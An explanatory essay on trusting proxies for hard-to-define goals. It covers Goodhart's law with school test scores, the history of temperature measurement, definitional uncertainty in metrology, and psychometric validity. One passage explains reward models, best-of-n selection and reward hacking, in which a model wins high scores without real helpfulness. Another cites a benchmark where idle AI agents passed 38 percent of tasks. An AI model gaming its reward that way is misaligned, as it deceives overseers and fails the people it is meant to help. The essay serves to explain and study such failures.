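# Can a Proxy for a Hard-to-Define Goal Be Trusted? Measurement Uncertainty and Optimisation

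## What a proxy is and three things that trusting one can mean

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot measure directly. Doctors treat high blood pressure to prevent strokes that may be years away. Central banks have set policy according to the money supply in order to control inflation. Proxies are often unavoidable, so the question is how far to trust them.

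A school system is a good running example. Parents and legislators want it to provide education, but what they can see is test scores. In the United States, a lot of money has depended on those scores. By the spring of 2002, nearly every state held schools accountable for their scores in some way, according to the economists Kane and Staiger in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*. California alone spent nearly $700 million on rewards in 2001, including bonuses of up to $25,000 for some teachers.

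### Goal, proxy and discrepancy

The goal, V, is what people actually want, whether or not anyone can define or measure it exactly. The proxy, M, is the test score in this example. The Greek letter ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them, M − V, whatever its cause, so M = V + ξ. Suppose that a school's pupils have learned enough to deserve an average of 70, but they score 74. Then ξ is 4, though in practice people see only the 74.

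The equation requires V to have a value on the same scale as M, which is a generous assumption for education. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists things people may want from schooling, including fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity, satisfaction with life and informed citizens, and points out that they are hard to measure and often conflict. If a school board has not decided which of these it wants, some of the doubt about the score comes from the incomplete definition and would remain no matter how good the test was. Measurement specialists call this definitional uncertainty.

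Other errors come from the measurement itself, and these can be random or systematic. Random error changes when someone repeats the measurement. Kane and Staiger note that the median American elementary school had only 69 pupils per grade, so a few very able or very unruly children, or a dog barking in the parking lot on test day, can move its average score. For a school of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) stretched from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools. Systematic error stays the same when the measurement is repeated. For example, a reading test that contains only short passages will fail every year to measure the ability to follow a long book. Averaging over several years reduces random error but not systematic error.

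A steady score is therefore not necessarily accurate. Kane and Staiger attributed only 13 percent of the variance in average fourth-grade math scores among the largest fifth of North Carolina schools to factors that did not last, and 27 percent among the smallest fifth. But they warn that much of the lasting variance may reflect the families a school draws on rather than what its teachers do. For anyone who wants to judge the teaching, that part of the score is a very stable systematic error.

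### Putting pressure on a score

To optimise a proxy is to choose or change things so that it goes up. Optimisation pressure is how far this moves the results from the starting distribution, which is the mix of things that would have existed without optimisation. A school board that closes the lowest-scoring 5 percent of its schools applies a little pressure, while a board that finds the highest-scoring school in a thousand and remakes all the others to match it applies a lot.

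Machine learning has its own terms for this. Suppose a company wants software that writes helpful explanations for pupils. Teachers compare pairs of explanations and mark the better one, and the company trains a model, called a reward model, to predict their choices and score any explanation. The score is M, and real helpfulness is V. The company can then train a second model to write explanations that score highly. Or it can use a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the second model writes n explanations and the company keeps the one with the highest score. There is no optimisation pressure when n = 1, and the pressure grows with n. When n = 1,000, the pupil reads the highest-scoring of 1,000 explanations. Researchers call it reward hacking when the writing model achieves high scores in ways that do not help pupils.

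A common measure of the pressure is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's new probability and its old one, averaged over outcomes drawn from the new distribution. Replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads nine times in ten gives a divergence of about 0.53 bits. Replacing it with one that always lands heads gives exactly 1 bit, and keeping the fair coin gives zero. For a writing model the outcomes are whole texts, and the divergence grows as the model comes to favour texts that it would once rarely have produced. KL divergence measures only the distance between the distributions, so a large value can accompany a large gain in V or a large gain in ξ alone.

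### Reading, choosing and raising

Trusting a proxy can mean using it to learn how well the goal is being met, using it to choose among existing options, or acting to raise it. These uses need different evidence. The 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* similarly says that evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score for a particular use, not the test itself.

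For reading, M has to move with V across the cases and under the conditions in which someone reads it. American state tests do fairly well by this standard. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min compared two-year changes in state test scores with changes on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and has few consequences for their schools. After allowing for noise, they estimated the correlation between the two sets of changes at 0.74 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The state tests also overstated progress relative to NAEP, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years on average (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread). A reader who knows of a steady overstatement can subtract it. In some cases an adjusted state result was a better guide to the true NAEP trend than the observed NAEP result,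 because NAEP's samples are small and its trends noisy. But these comparisons only show how well two proxies agree, so they would not reveal anything that both tests leave out.

Using M to choose between options requires more. M has to rank the options roughly correctly, especially at the top, where the choice is made, and its errors must not favour one kind of option over another. From 1997 North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest average gains in test scores each year. Kane and Staiger found that 27.7 percent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once in four years, and that the smallest schools were 23 times more likely to win than the largest. Small schools probably don't teach so much better, since they were also overrepresented at the bottom of the table. All but one of the elementary schools that the state selected for an assistance team were in the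 smallest four tenths. Averages over few pupils vary widely, so small schools are more likely to land at either extreme. Among the smallest fifth of schools, 56 percent of the variance in gains came from sampling and other factors that did not last. The same scores could still be used to estimate the average gain across all the state's schools, because most of the luck cancels out over that many pupils.

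Raising M deliberately requires causal evidence that whatever people do to increase the score will also advance the goal. A correlation observed before anyone tried to raise the score cannot establish this. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, then announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. The observation was sound, but the new rule rewards any question, including ones that get in the way of learning.

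Something similar seems to have happened across Texas in the 1990s. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results counted in evaluating teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the gains on this test with the state's gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of pupils, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. If NAEP is roughly right, the children did read better, but more than half of the rise in M was a rise in ξ. The gap between the two gains, at least 0.16 in four years, is well above the later national average that reardon and colleagues found, which would come to 0.10 over the same time.

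NAEP is an imperfect check on state test gains. It may test somewhat different skills, and pupils may not try hard on a test that does not count. Klein and colleagues accept both points, but reply that effort should be about equally low every year and so should not distort a comparison of gains. The difference in skills is harder to dismiss, though a skill that appears on only one reading test is probably not what most parents mean by reading. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz made this point to Education Week (2008) about Kentucky's state test gains, which he called "bogus". Fourth-grade reading scores there rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP.

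Proxy failure in the strict sense means that the proxy rises while the goal falls. Kentucky is a possible case, but Texas is not, since both measures rose there. A University of Bonn (2023) interview describes a starker case from colonial Hanoi. The French government paid a reward for every rat's tail, and soon people were releasing tailless rats, presumably to breed, and some set up rat farms.

So a state's test scores can be a decent indicator of how its pupils are doing, even when paying people to raise those scores would be a bad idea. A state can easily create an incentive to raise scores by accident. In the early 2000s, thirty states turned their published scores into an overall rating for each school, often a letter grade. A principal who sees that grade in the newspaper has a reason to raise it, even if the state only meant to inform the public.

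### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote

This family of problems is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It began as a narrower remark about monetary policy. In an account reposted in 2018 as *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalls that central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had been most steadily related to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart writes that this was a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

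The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a related idea, apparently earlier, by studying social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes one version: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's cases, a teaching experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors by their pupils' score gains, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

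The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. She was adapting a phrase of Keith Hoskin's.

These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about a relation between two quantities, and it can come true without anyone cheating. The money supply figures can remain accurate while they stop predicting inflation. Campbell's is about people under pressure, with corruption increasing as a measure is used more. Campbell also expected damage to the schooling (V) as well as to the scores (M), which is missing from Goodhart's sentence. Strathern's wording covers every measure and every target, because it has neither Goodhart's "tend to" nor Campbell's "the more".

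Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. Davies gives two counterexamples in the undated essay *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets temperature without making temperature a bad measure, and the number of infections was a very good measure of success in the campaign against smallpox. Davies concludes that people should set targets for the thing they care about rather than something they believe is related to it. On this view, what people call "teaching to the test" is really a failure to test for the outcomes they want. The advice is sound where such a test exists. Judging by Manheim's list of what people want from schooling, education may have no such test, in which case people must choose between imperfect proxies.

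### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which optimisation can undo the relation between a proxy and a goal into four mechanisms.

They call the simplest one regressional. Good teaching and good luck both raise M, so a board that picks the top-scoring schools selects for both, and the schools it picks are on average worse than their scores suggest. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

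In the extremal case, selection reaches proxy values so extreme that their usual relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, test scores may track learning well across ordinary schools, but the few schools with near-perfect scores may do little except drill for the test.

The causal mechanism requires the authority itself to intervene. For example, if the board pays for every pupil to have lessons in test technique, scores go up with little improvement in what the test was meant to measure.

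In the adversarial case, other people influence the proxy to serve their own aims. A principal whose bonus depends on the average score can raise it by arranging for weak pupils to miss the test, and Kane and Staiger note that the exemption rules gave staff considerable room to do this. Massachusetts and Colorado responded by counting absent pupils as having failed.

The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only that someone selects by the score, so they can mislead a board even when the schools don't know about the ranking. Several mechanisms can operate at once, and fixing one may not fix the others. Strict supervision of the exam hall would have stopped some of the cheating in the American states, but it would not have stopped small schools from winning banners because of a lucky year.

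## How a quantity without a definition comes to be measured

A school board can read M off a results sheet, but it cannot look up V to see how far off the score is. Anyone who measures something they cannot observe directly has the same problem. They need the true values to check their instrument, but they need an instrument to get the true values. Philosophers call this the coordination problem, because the task is to connect an abstract quantity with a procedure that measures it.

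In 1600 people could tell hot from cold, but they had no definition of temperature, no unit and no reliable thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, describes how physicists went on to develop a precise scale. Perhaps social scientists can do the same for education or well-being.

### Checking an instrument without the answers

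Suppose someone wants to know the temperature of a bath (X) and can see only the height of the liquid in a glass tube (Y). They need a rule that turns heights into temperatures, X = f(Y). To test the rule, they would have to compare its results with the bath's actual temperature, which is what they are trying to find out. Reading the tube more often doesn't help, because it only adds values of Y, and the test also needs values of X.

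One solution is to define each quantity by the operations that measure it, as the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 (described in Tal, 2013, *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*). Temperature would then be whatever the thermometer shows. But this makes every instrument reliable by definition. If education is whatever the test measures, then ξ is always zero, and a second test measures a second kind of education.

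The physicist Ernst Mach took a milder view. Different fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and Mach held that there is no fact about which expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. Some choices in measurement are conventions, such as using Celsius rather than Fahrenheit. But Tal objects that Mach and his successors treated the choice of a standard as a mere convenience and overlooked how much experiments had narrowed the options.

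### From sensation to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading in the lukewarm water whether it was in hot or cold water before. It is like a thermometer without numbers. Its fluid expands as it warms, which shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much.

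People first accepted thermoscopes because they mostly matched sensation, with the fluid standing higher in things that felt hotter. Under what Chang calls the principle of respect, a new standard has to agree well enough with the old one but can overrule it in particular cases. The lukewarm water is a good case for trusting the thermoscope over the hands, since the two hands give contradictory sensations.

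To put numbers on a thermoscope, its maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers worked from private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Fixed points proposed around then included melting butter, deep caves, the heat of blood and the hottest water a person could bear to hold a hand in. Even without numbers, a thermoscope can rule out the worst of these, such as a cave where the fluid stops at a different height each season.

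In 1776 the Royal Society of London had to set up a committee on the boiling point of water, which had seemed a much better fixed point. The boiling point changes with air pressure, so the committee recommended a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan who had studied boiling for years, found that water also warmed by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a full boil, which was a worse problem. He suspected that dissolved air was responsible, and spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The purged water did not boil until it reached 112.2°C. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.000°C in a metal vessel and at 101.232°C in a glass one.

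Thermometers that relied on boiling water had therefore shown that water does not boil at a fixed temperature. The solution was to put the thermometer in the steam, which was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C even when the water below it boiled at over 105°C. A century after the committee met, John Aitken found that steam can also stray from its usual temperature if the air contains no dust. Chang comments that people were lucky, because ordinary water contains air and ordinary air contains dust, so the standard worked in any normal workshop. People removed or corrected for the causes of variation they could find, and ignored the small variations that were left.

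### Regnault's test

Two fixed points do not determine the scale between them. Makers marked 0 and 100 on the tube and divided the space into equal parts, which assumes that the fluid expands evenly. But when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer 26.

De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should come to a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the halfway point was 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc judged mercury the best. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton denied this, and nobody could settle the disagreement without a thermometer that both sides trusted.

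In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their glass also expands, and different kinds of glass expand differently. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Regnault then compared two air thermometers containing air at different densities. Up to about 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

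Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. This apparent circularity is not a serious problem, because the tubes held so little air that an error in the correction hardly affected the result, and because the test was whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

The test assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Without this principle, disagreement between two thermometers would not count against either. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove it. Most people would accept it for the temperature of a bath, but it is far less obvious for the quality of a school.

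Agreement is also only a minimum requirement. Thermometers all stuck at 20 degrees would agree perfectly. Regnault's test could not have decided between two types of thermometer that each passed it but disagreed with each other. There is always something else to vary, so at some point, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes, someone has to judge that the agreement is good enough to build on.

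### A definition arrives last

Air passed the test, but a scale based on air still depended on one substance. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised Regnault's work but called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, Thomson looked for a scale independent of any material and found a basis for one in the theory of heat engines. Sadi Carnot had shown that the work an ideal engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures it runs between, not on whether the cylinder contains steam or air.

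In 1854 Thomson revised the definition to a ratio, T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂, where Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at the hotter temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at the colder temperature T₂. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the absolute temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3.

Temperature now had a definition that didn't depend on any thermometer, about 250 years after people began trying to measure it. But the definition relied on an ideal engine, which nobody can build. Thomson and James Joule solved this problem by showing that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would read absolute temperature exactly, and then measuring how far real gases depart from the ideal. They let gas flow through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, whereas real gases usually cool slightly, and the size of the change gives the correction.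 According to the table in the NYU notes, an air thermometer was never off by more than about 0.41 degrees between 0 and 300°C, so the old instrument had been nearly right, and the new definition made it possible to improve it.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People accept an imperfect system of knowledge, use it to learn more, and then use what they learned to refine or correct the system. For example, Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The mixing vessel should start at the mixture's temperature so that it doesn't warm or cool the mixture, but that temperature is what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, mixing them, reading the thermometer, and then repeating the experiment with the vessel at that reading. In each round, the vessel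 starts closer to the right temperature and affects the result less.

In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier did the same with the absolute scale. A real gas obeys pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is its pressure, v its volume, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. The small correction φ depends on T, so they could not calculate one without the other. They used the air thermometer's reading in place of T to calculate φ, then used φ to correct the reading. They could then repeat the calculation with the corrected reading.

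This works because φ is tiny and changes little with temperature. At 300°C, an error of 0.4 degrees in T changes φ by about 0.2 percent, which shifts the corrected temperature by less than a thousandth of a degree. So an error in the starting point nearly vanishes in one round. If the correction had been large and very sensitive to T, each round might have increased the error. Chang points out that one must check that the corrections shrink for each gas and that the different gases end up at the same scale.

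The NYU notes quote Chang's view that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement" when deciding whether a measurement has improved, since nobody can see how far away the true value is. People can see other improvements. The thermoscope resolved the contradiction between two hands that feel the same water differently. Numerical scales let people compare differences as well as order. Air thermometers made the reading independent of the kind of glass, and the absolute scale made it independent of the gas. Some of these steps added detail to what people already believed, and others corrected it. Chang compares the corrections to noticing the scratches on a pair of glasses while looking through them.

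The method is not guaranteed to work. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, though nobody had good reason to think that clay shrinks evenly. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang concludes in the NYU notes that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement is some evidence for them, since independent methods are unlikely to share an error by chance. The evidence is weaker if the methods have a common source of error, as two written exams for the same pupils may well have.

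### The uncertainty that a vague definition leaves

"The temperature of boiling water" turned out to be an incomplete description. Several temperatures fit it equally well until someone specifies the pressure, the vessel and the air in the water, and using a more precise thermometer does not settle which one is meant.

Measurement specialists call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the field's standard vocabulary, says that definitional uncertainty comes from the limited detail in any definition of a measurand, and that it is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand. Adding detail to the definition changes this minimum. Moving the thermometer from the water to the steam lowered the minimum.

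Definitional uncertainty affects physical quantities as well as vague social goals. Engineers who make computer chips need to know the width of lines far too small to see, but *Titanic overconfidence* (2026) points out that this could mean the width at the top of the line, at the bottom, or some kind of average. The paper explains that an inadequate definition admits "a range of correct values". Kacker goes further in *True value and uncertainty in measurement*, saying that the description of any ordinary measurand is necessarily incomplete because it specifies only the significant influences.

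For a chip the range may be a few atoms wide, but for a school it can cover much of the scale. Suppose that a school board has three reasonable definitions of a good school in mind and that somebody could find the exact value of three schools on each:

| Definition of a good school | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils know the syllabus | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| Pupils can reason about new problems | 70 | 70 | 55 |
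| Pupils are ready for adult life | 80 | 65 | 60 |

If Ash scores 74 on the state test, its ξ is 14, 4 or −6, depending on which definition the board has in mind. If the board treats the three definitions as equally good, these values have a standard deviation of about 8.2 points. Random test error with a standard deviation of 5 would raise the combined standard deviation to √(8.2² + 5²), or about 9.6. A test five times as precise would reduce this to about 8.2, and a perfect test would still leave it at about 8.2. The board can reduce it further only by deciding what it means by a good school.

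The board may not always need to choose a definition. Cedar comes last on every one, so the board can send help there first. Ash and Birch change places depending on the definition, and no amount of testing will show which is better. Choosing the syllabus definition because the test fits it best would only make the uncertainty look smaller. If parents still want things that definition leaves out, the score now has a systematic error because it omits them.

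### Doubt about which value?

In 2025 metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, began a public argument about what uncertainty is, in a debate hosted that July by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Since 2008 their vocabulary has defined measurement uncertainty as a non-negative parameter, such as a standard deviation, that describes the spread of values someone could attribute to the measurand (the quantity being measured). BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* (2025) gives the proposed replacement as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement".

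Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, traces the new wording to a 2015 guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which referred to doubt about the "true value". The current proposal drops "true" as redundant and would not change how laboratories work. Walter Bich, who leads the JCGM working group on uncertainty, made the case for it at the webinar. In his slides, *Measurement uncertainty* (2025), Bich argues that the old definition describes one way of expressing uncertainty rather than uncertainty itself, and that modern methods often produce a probability distribution instead of a single parameter.

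*What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025) objects to three changes in the proposed definition. Uncertainty would become a state of mind instead of a mathematical object. It would concern a true value, which is generally unknown, instead of the measured values people have. And because the definition refers to "the" value, it would apply only to measurands with exactly one true value. The paper argues that most everyday measurands don't meet this condition because their definitions leave some details unspecified. It prefers to broaden the old definition, for example by replacing "parameter" with "mathematical entity".

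The last objection matters most for a goal like education. A board that knows Ash's three values exactly still cannot say how good the school is, because it has not decided which definition to use. Describing this as doubt about the true value would wrongly suggest that more testing could help. Bich's slides acknowledge that uniqueness is controversial, and they also provide a basis for a reply. The existing guide says that if only a distribution of values can represent something, the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution. Similarly, the board could sensibly treat its three definitions as three measurands and publish 60, 70 and 80 side by side, but this would concede that "the quality of the school" has no single value. On either view, it would be wrong to report 70 with a small margin of error.

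The latest draft of the vocabulary keeps the old definition for now, because the two working groups failed to agree. About 450 people answered a poll during the webinar, and two thirds favoured the new wording, but half also said they needed more justification for it, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, a draft on which members could vote from April to July 2026, still has an entry for definitional uncertainty.

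### Well-being and earthquakes

If the trouble with education is that nobody has decided what it means, someone has to decide. Physicists changed the meaning of "temperature" as their work progressed, with little objection. Well-being is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Saying that someone has high well-being partly means that their life is going well, so changing the definition changes what counts as a good life. In 2013, Tal doubted that iteration could work for well-being as it did in physics, because whether a questionnaire measures the right thing depends partly on ethical considerations that differ from one setting to another.

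*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) describes three options for researchers who study a thick concept such as well-being. They can turn it into a technical term and stop worrying about its ordinary meaning, make the value judgement themselves, or let the people affected help to make it. Alexandrova and Fabian favour the last option whenever the research is close to policy, because the definition then affects people's lives. They mention researchers in Britain who identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended talking therapy as the most cost-effective policy. A government that followed this recommendation could move welfare money into therapy, or even make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit. People who would have chosen another definition of well-being could reasonably object.

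They tried out their approach with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial trouble that wanted to know whether it was helping its clients to "thrive". A first survey drew 1,550 responses. A working group of people with experience of hardship, charity staff and academics then carried out 23 interviews and agreed on a theory of thriving. Twelve more people who had been through hardship reviewed the theory at a workshop and mostly suggested changes to the wording. *The Value of Researcher Reflexivity in the Coproduction of Public Policy*, a later account of the project, reports that the theory now informs the charity's work.

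So people without technical training can help define a thick concept and agree on a definition that an organisation finds useful. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that they had possible survey questions but no fully validated scale. Validation roughly means checking that the answers behave as a measure of thriving should. The agreement also covers only the clients of one charity. A national statistic would have to satisfy people who disagree much more, and Alexandrova and Fabian accept that their method may not suit it.

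Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, doubts that a definition chosen in this way can lead to real quantities. For Ohnesorge, quantifying something means being justified in using an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing. It took centuries to develop such a scale for temperature. Those who want to fit measures to people's values assume that such a scale can be developed in many ways, one for each group and its values, but Ohnesorge finds no evidence for this.

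Earthquakes provide evidence against it. Early scales ranked earthquake intensity by what people felt and saw. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, based on signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". Residents of earthquake zones helped design such scales and sent in reports, and the resulting maps showed where it was dangerous to build. But nobody could say that the step from level III to V was as large as the step from V to VII, and different signs could put the same earthquake at different levels in the same place. After about a century of work, intensity was no closer to being measured on an interval scale.

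Charles Richter's magnitude scale of 1935 gave each earthquake a single number, based on the largest swing of a seismograph and the distance to the epicentre. Its successor, the moment scale, multiplies the area of the fault that slipped by the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. The result can be measured consistently across regions and instruments, and equal differences have a clear physical meaning. To achieve this, however, seismologists redefined the size of an earthquake as something that happens deep underground. One number per earthquake gives little indication of which streets will shake. To make progress in reducing the risk, seismologists in this century had to revive intensity scales, using reports from the public.

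Ohnesorge's case shows that a successful quantity may no longer measure what people originally cared about. In the report's notation, if V is the damage to a town, then seismic moment is a very precise M with a large ξ, because damage also depends on distance, soil and buildings. This is a single example, which Ohnesorge calls rare, so it does not show that this always happens. Nor does a century without progress on intensity prove that progress was impossible. Earthquakes also have a common physical cause that seismologists could turn to. Nobody knows whether well-being has anything comparable, and if it does not, leaving out people's values would not produce a better scale.

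The two sides also need different things from a number. Alexandrova and Fabian note that most well-being scales only rank people, which Ohnesorge would not count as quantification. A ranking is enough for a charity that wants to know whether a client is doing better than last year, but averaging a thousand clients, or saying that one programme did twice as much good as another, assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Ohnesorge sees no purely scientific reason why seismologists had to pursue a quantitative scale instead of recording and reducing the effects of earthquakes. A town deciding where to build a hospital still needs a map of local shaking, even when it has measurements on the moment scale.

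## Testing whether a score tracks the intended quantity

A seismologist can measure an earthquake's moment very precisely and still not know which streets shook the most. Psychologists would describe this as the difference between reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error, so a reliable score hardly changes when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is how well the score reflects the attribute that people use it to measure. If the attribute is not directly observable, as with intelligence, anxiety or well-being, psychologists call it a construct.

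A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) mentions a test of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The tasks involved airline bookings, and agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of them, presumably because the right outcome was often to leave a booking alone. An agent that never acts will get the same 38 percent every time, even though it is useless for booking flights.

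### How noise weakens a correlation

People cannot compare M with V directly, so they usually compare it with something else that ought to depend on V. Random error in either measurement makes the correlation between them weaker. This effect is called attenuation, and its size is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between pupils' reading ability and their understanding of history lessons is 0.70. Suppose also that the reading test has a reliability of 0.80 and teachers' ratings of understanding have a reliability of only 0.50. A school board that correlates the test scores with the ratings will get 0.70 × √(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.44.

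So a modest correlation can hide a strong relation. Researchers often invert the formula to recover the 0.70, but this works only if they know the reliabilities. If they assumed a reliability of 0.30 for the ratings, they would get about 0.90 instead.

The formula also assumes that the random errors in the two measures are unrelated. If one teacher marks the reading test and rates the pupils on the same afternoon, her mood affects both scores, and the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low. The formula does not correct for systematic error.

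Making a test more reliable can make it less valid. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity", where internal consistency is how well the items in a test agree with each other. In a reading test, forty vocabulary questions would probably agree better than a mixture of vocabulary, summaries and long passages, but they would miss the other skills that reading requires.

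### A network of predictions

Validating a test would be easy if there were a perfect measure to compare it with, but usually the other measure is no better than the test. This is another case of the coordination problem. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether a drawing test reveals "compulsive rigidity" and checks it against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. It is hard to see why the drawing test should be judged against that rating, as if the rating were the truth.

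Cronbach and Meehl proposed using many imperfect comparisons at once. A theory of a construct implies that the construct should be related to some things and unrelated to others. They call these expected relations a nomological network (a network of laws), and each relation is a test that the score could fail.

They give an invented example of a questionnaire, X, that may measure proneness to anxiety. X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation alone could equally mean that X measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. But X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how badly a student thinks after painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest on average,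 followed by depressed patients, people without a diagnosis, and psychopaths. X barely correlates with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

If one of these predictions fails, the problem could be X, the other measure or the theory of anxiety, and the failed correlation alone can't show which. If several different predictions fail, it is harder to explain the failures without faulting X.

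A test may also become more trusted than the standard it was first checked against. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the way people came to trust thermometers over touch.

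They also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, instead of just declaring it valid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a puzzle that requires some creativity, perhaps 36 percent or more of its variance does reflect creativity. The true share would then lie between 36 and 84 percent, though the lower figure is tentative because the test and the puzzle may share something other than creativity.

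Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test whether a score tracks the intended quantity, and concludes that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

### Why agreement can come from the method

In 1959 Donald Campbell, the psychologist who also warned about social indicators, and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether two measures agree because they measure the same thing or because they use the same method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the full design, in which researchers measure every trait by every method and put all the correlations in a matrix.

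For example, a school might measure curiosity and self-discipline, each by a questionnaire for pupils and by teachers' ratings. These correlations are invented:

| | Curiosity (questionnaire) | Discipline (questionnaire) | Curiosity (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline (questionnaire) | 0.55 | | |
| Curiosity (teacher) | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
| Discipline (teacher) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The two measures of curiosity correlate at 0.30, and so do the two measures of discipline. Different traits measured by different methods correlate at only 0.15, so the scores contain some information about each trait. But the teachers' ratings of curiosity and discipline correlate at 0.60. Teachers probably give pupils they like high marks for everything, because if curious children really were disciplined, the other correlations between the traits should be high too.

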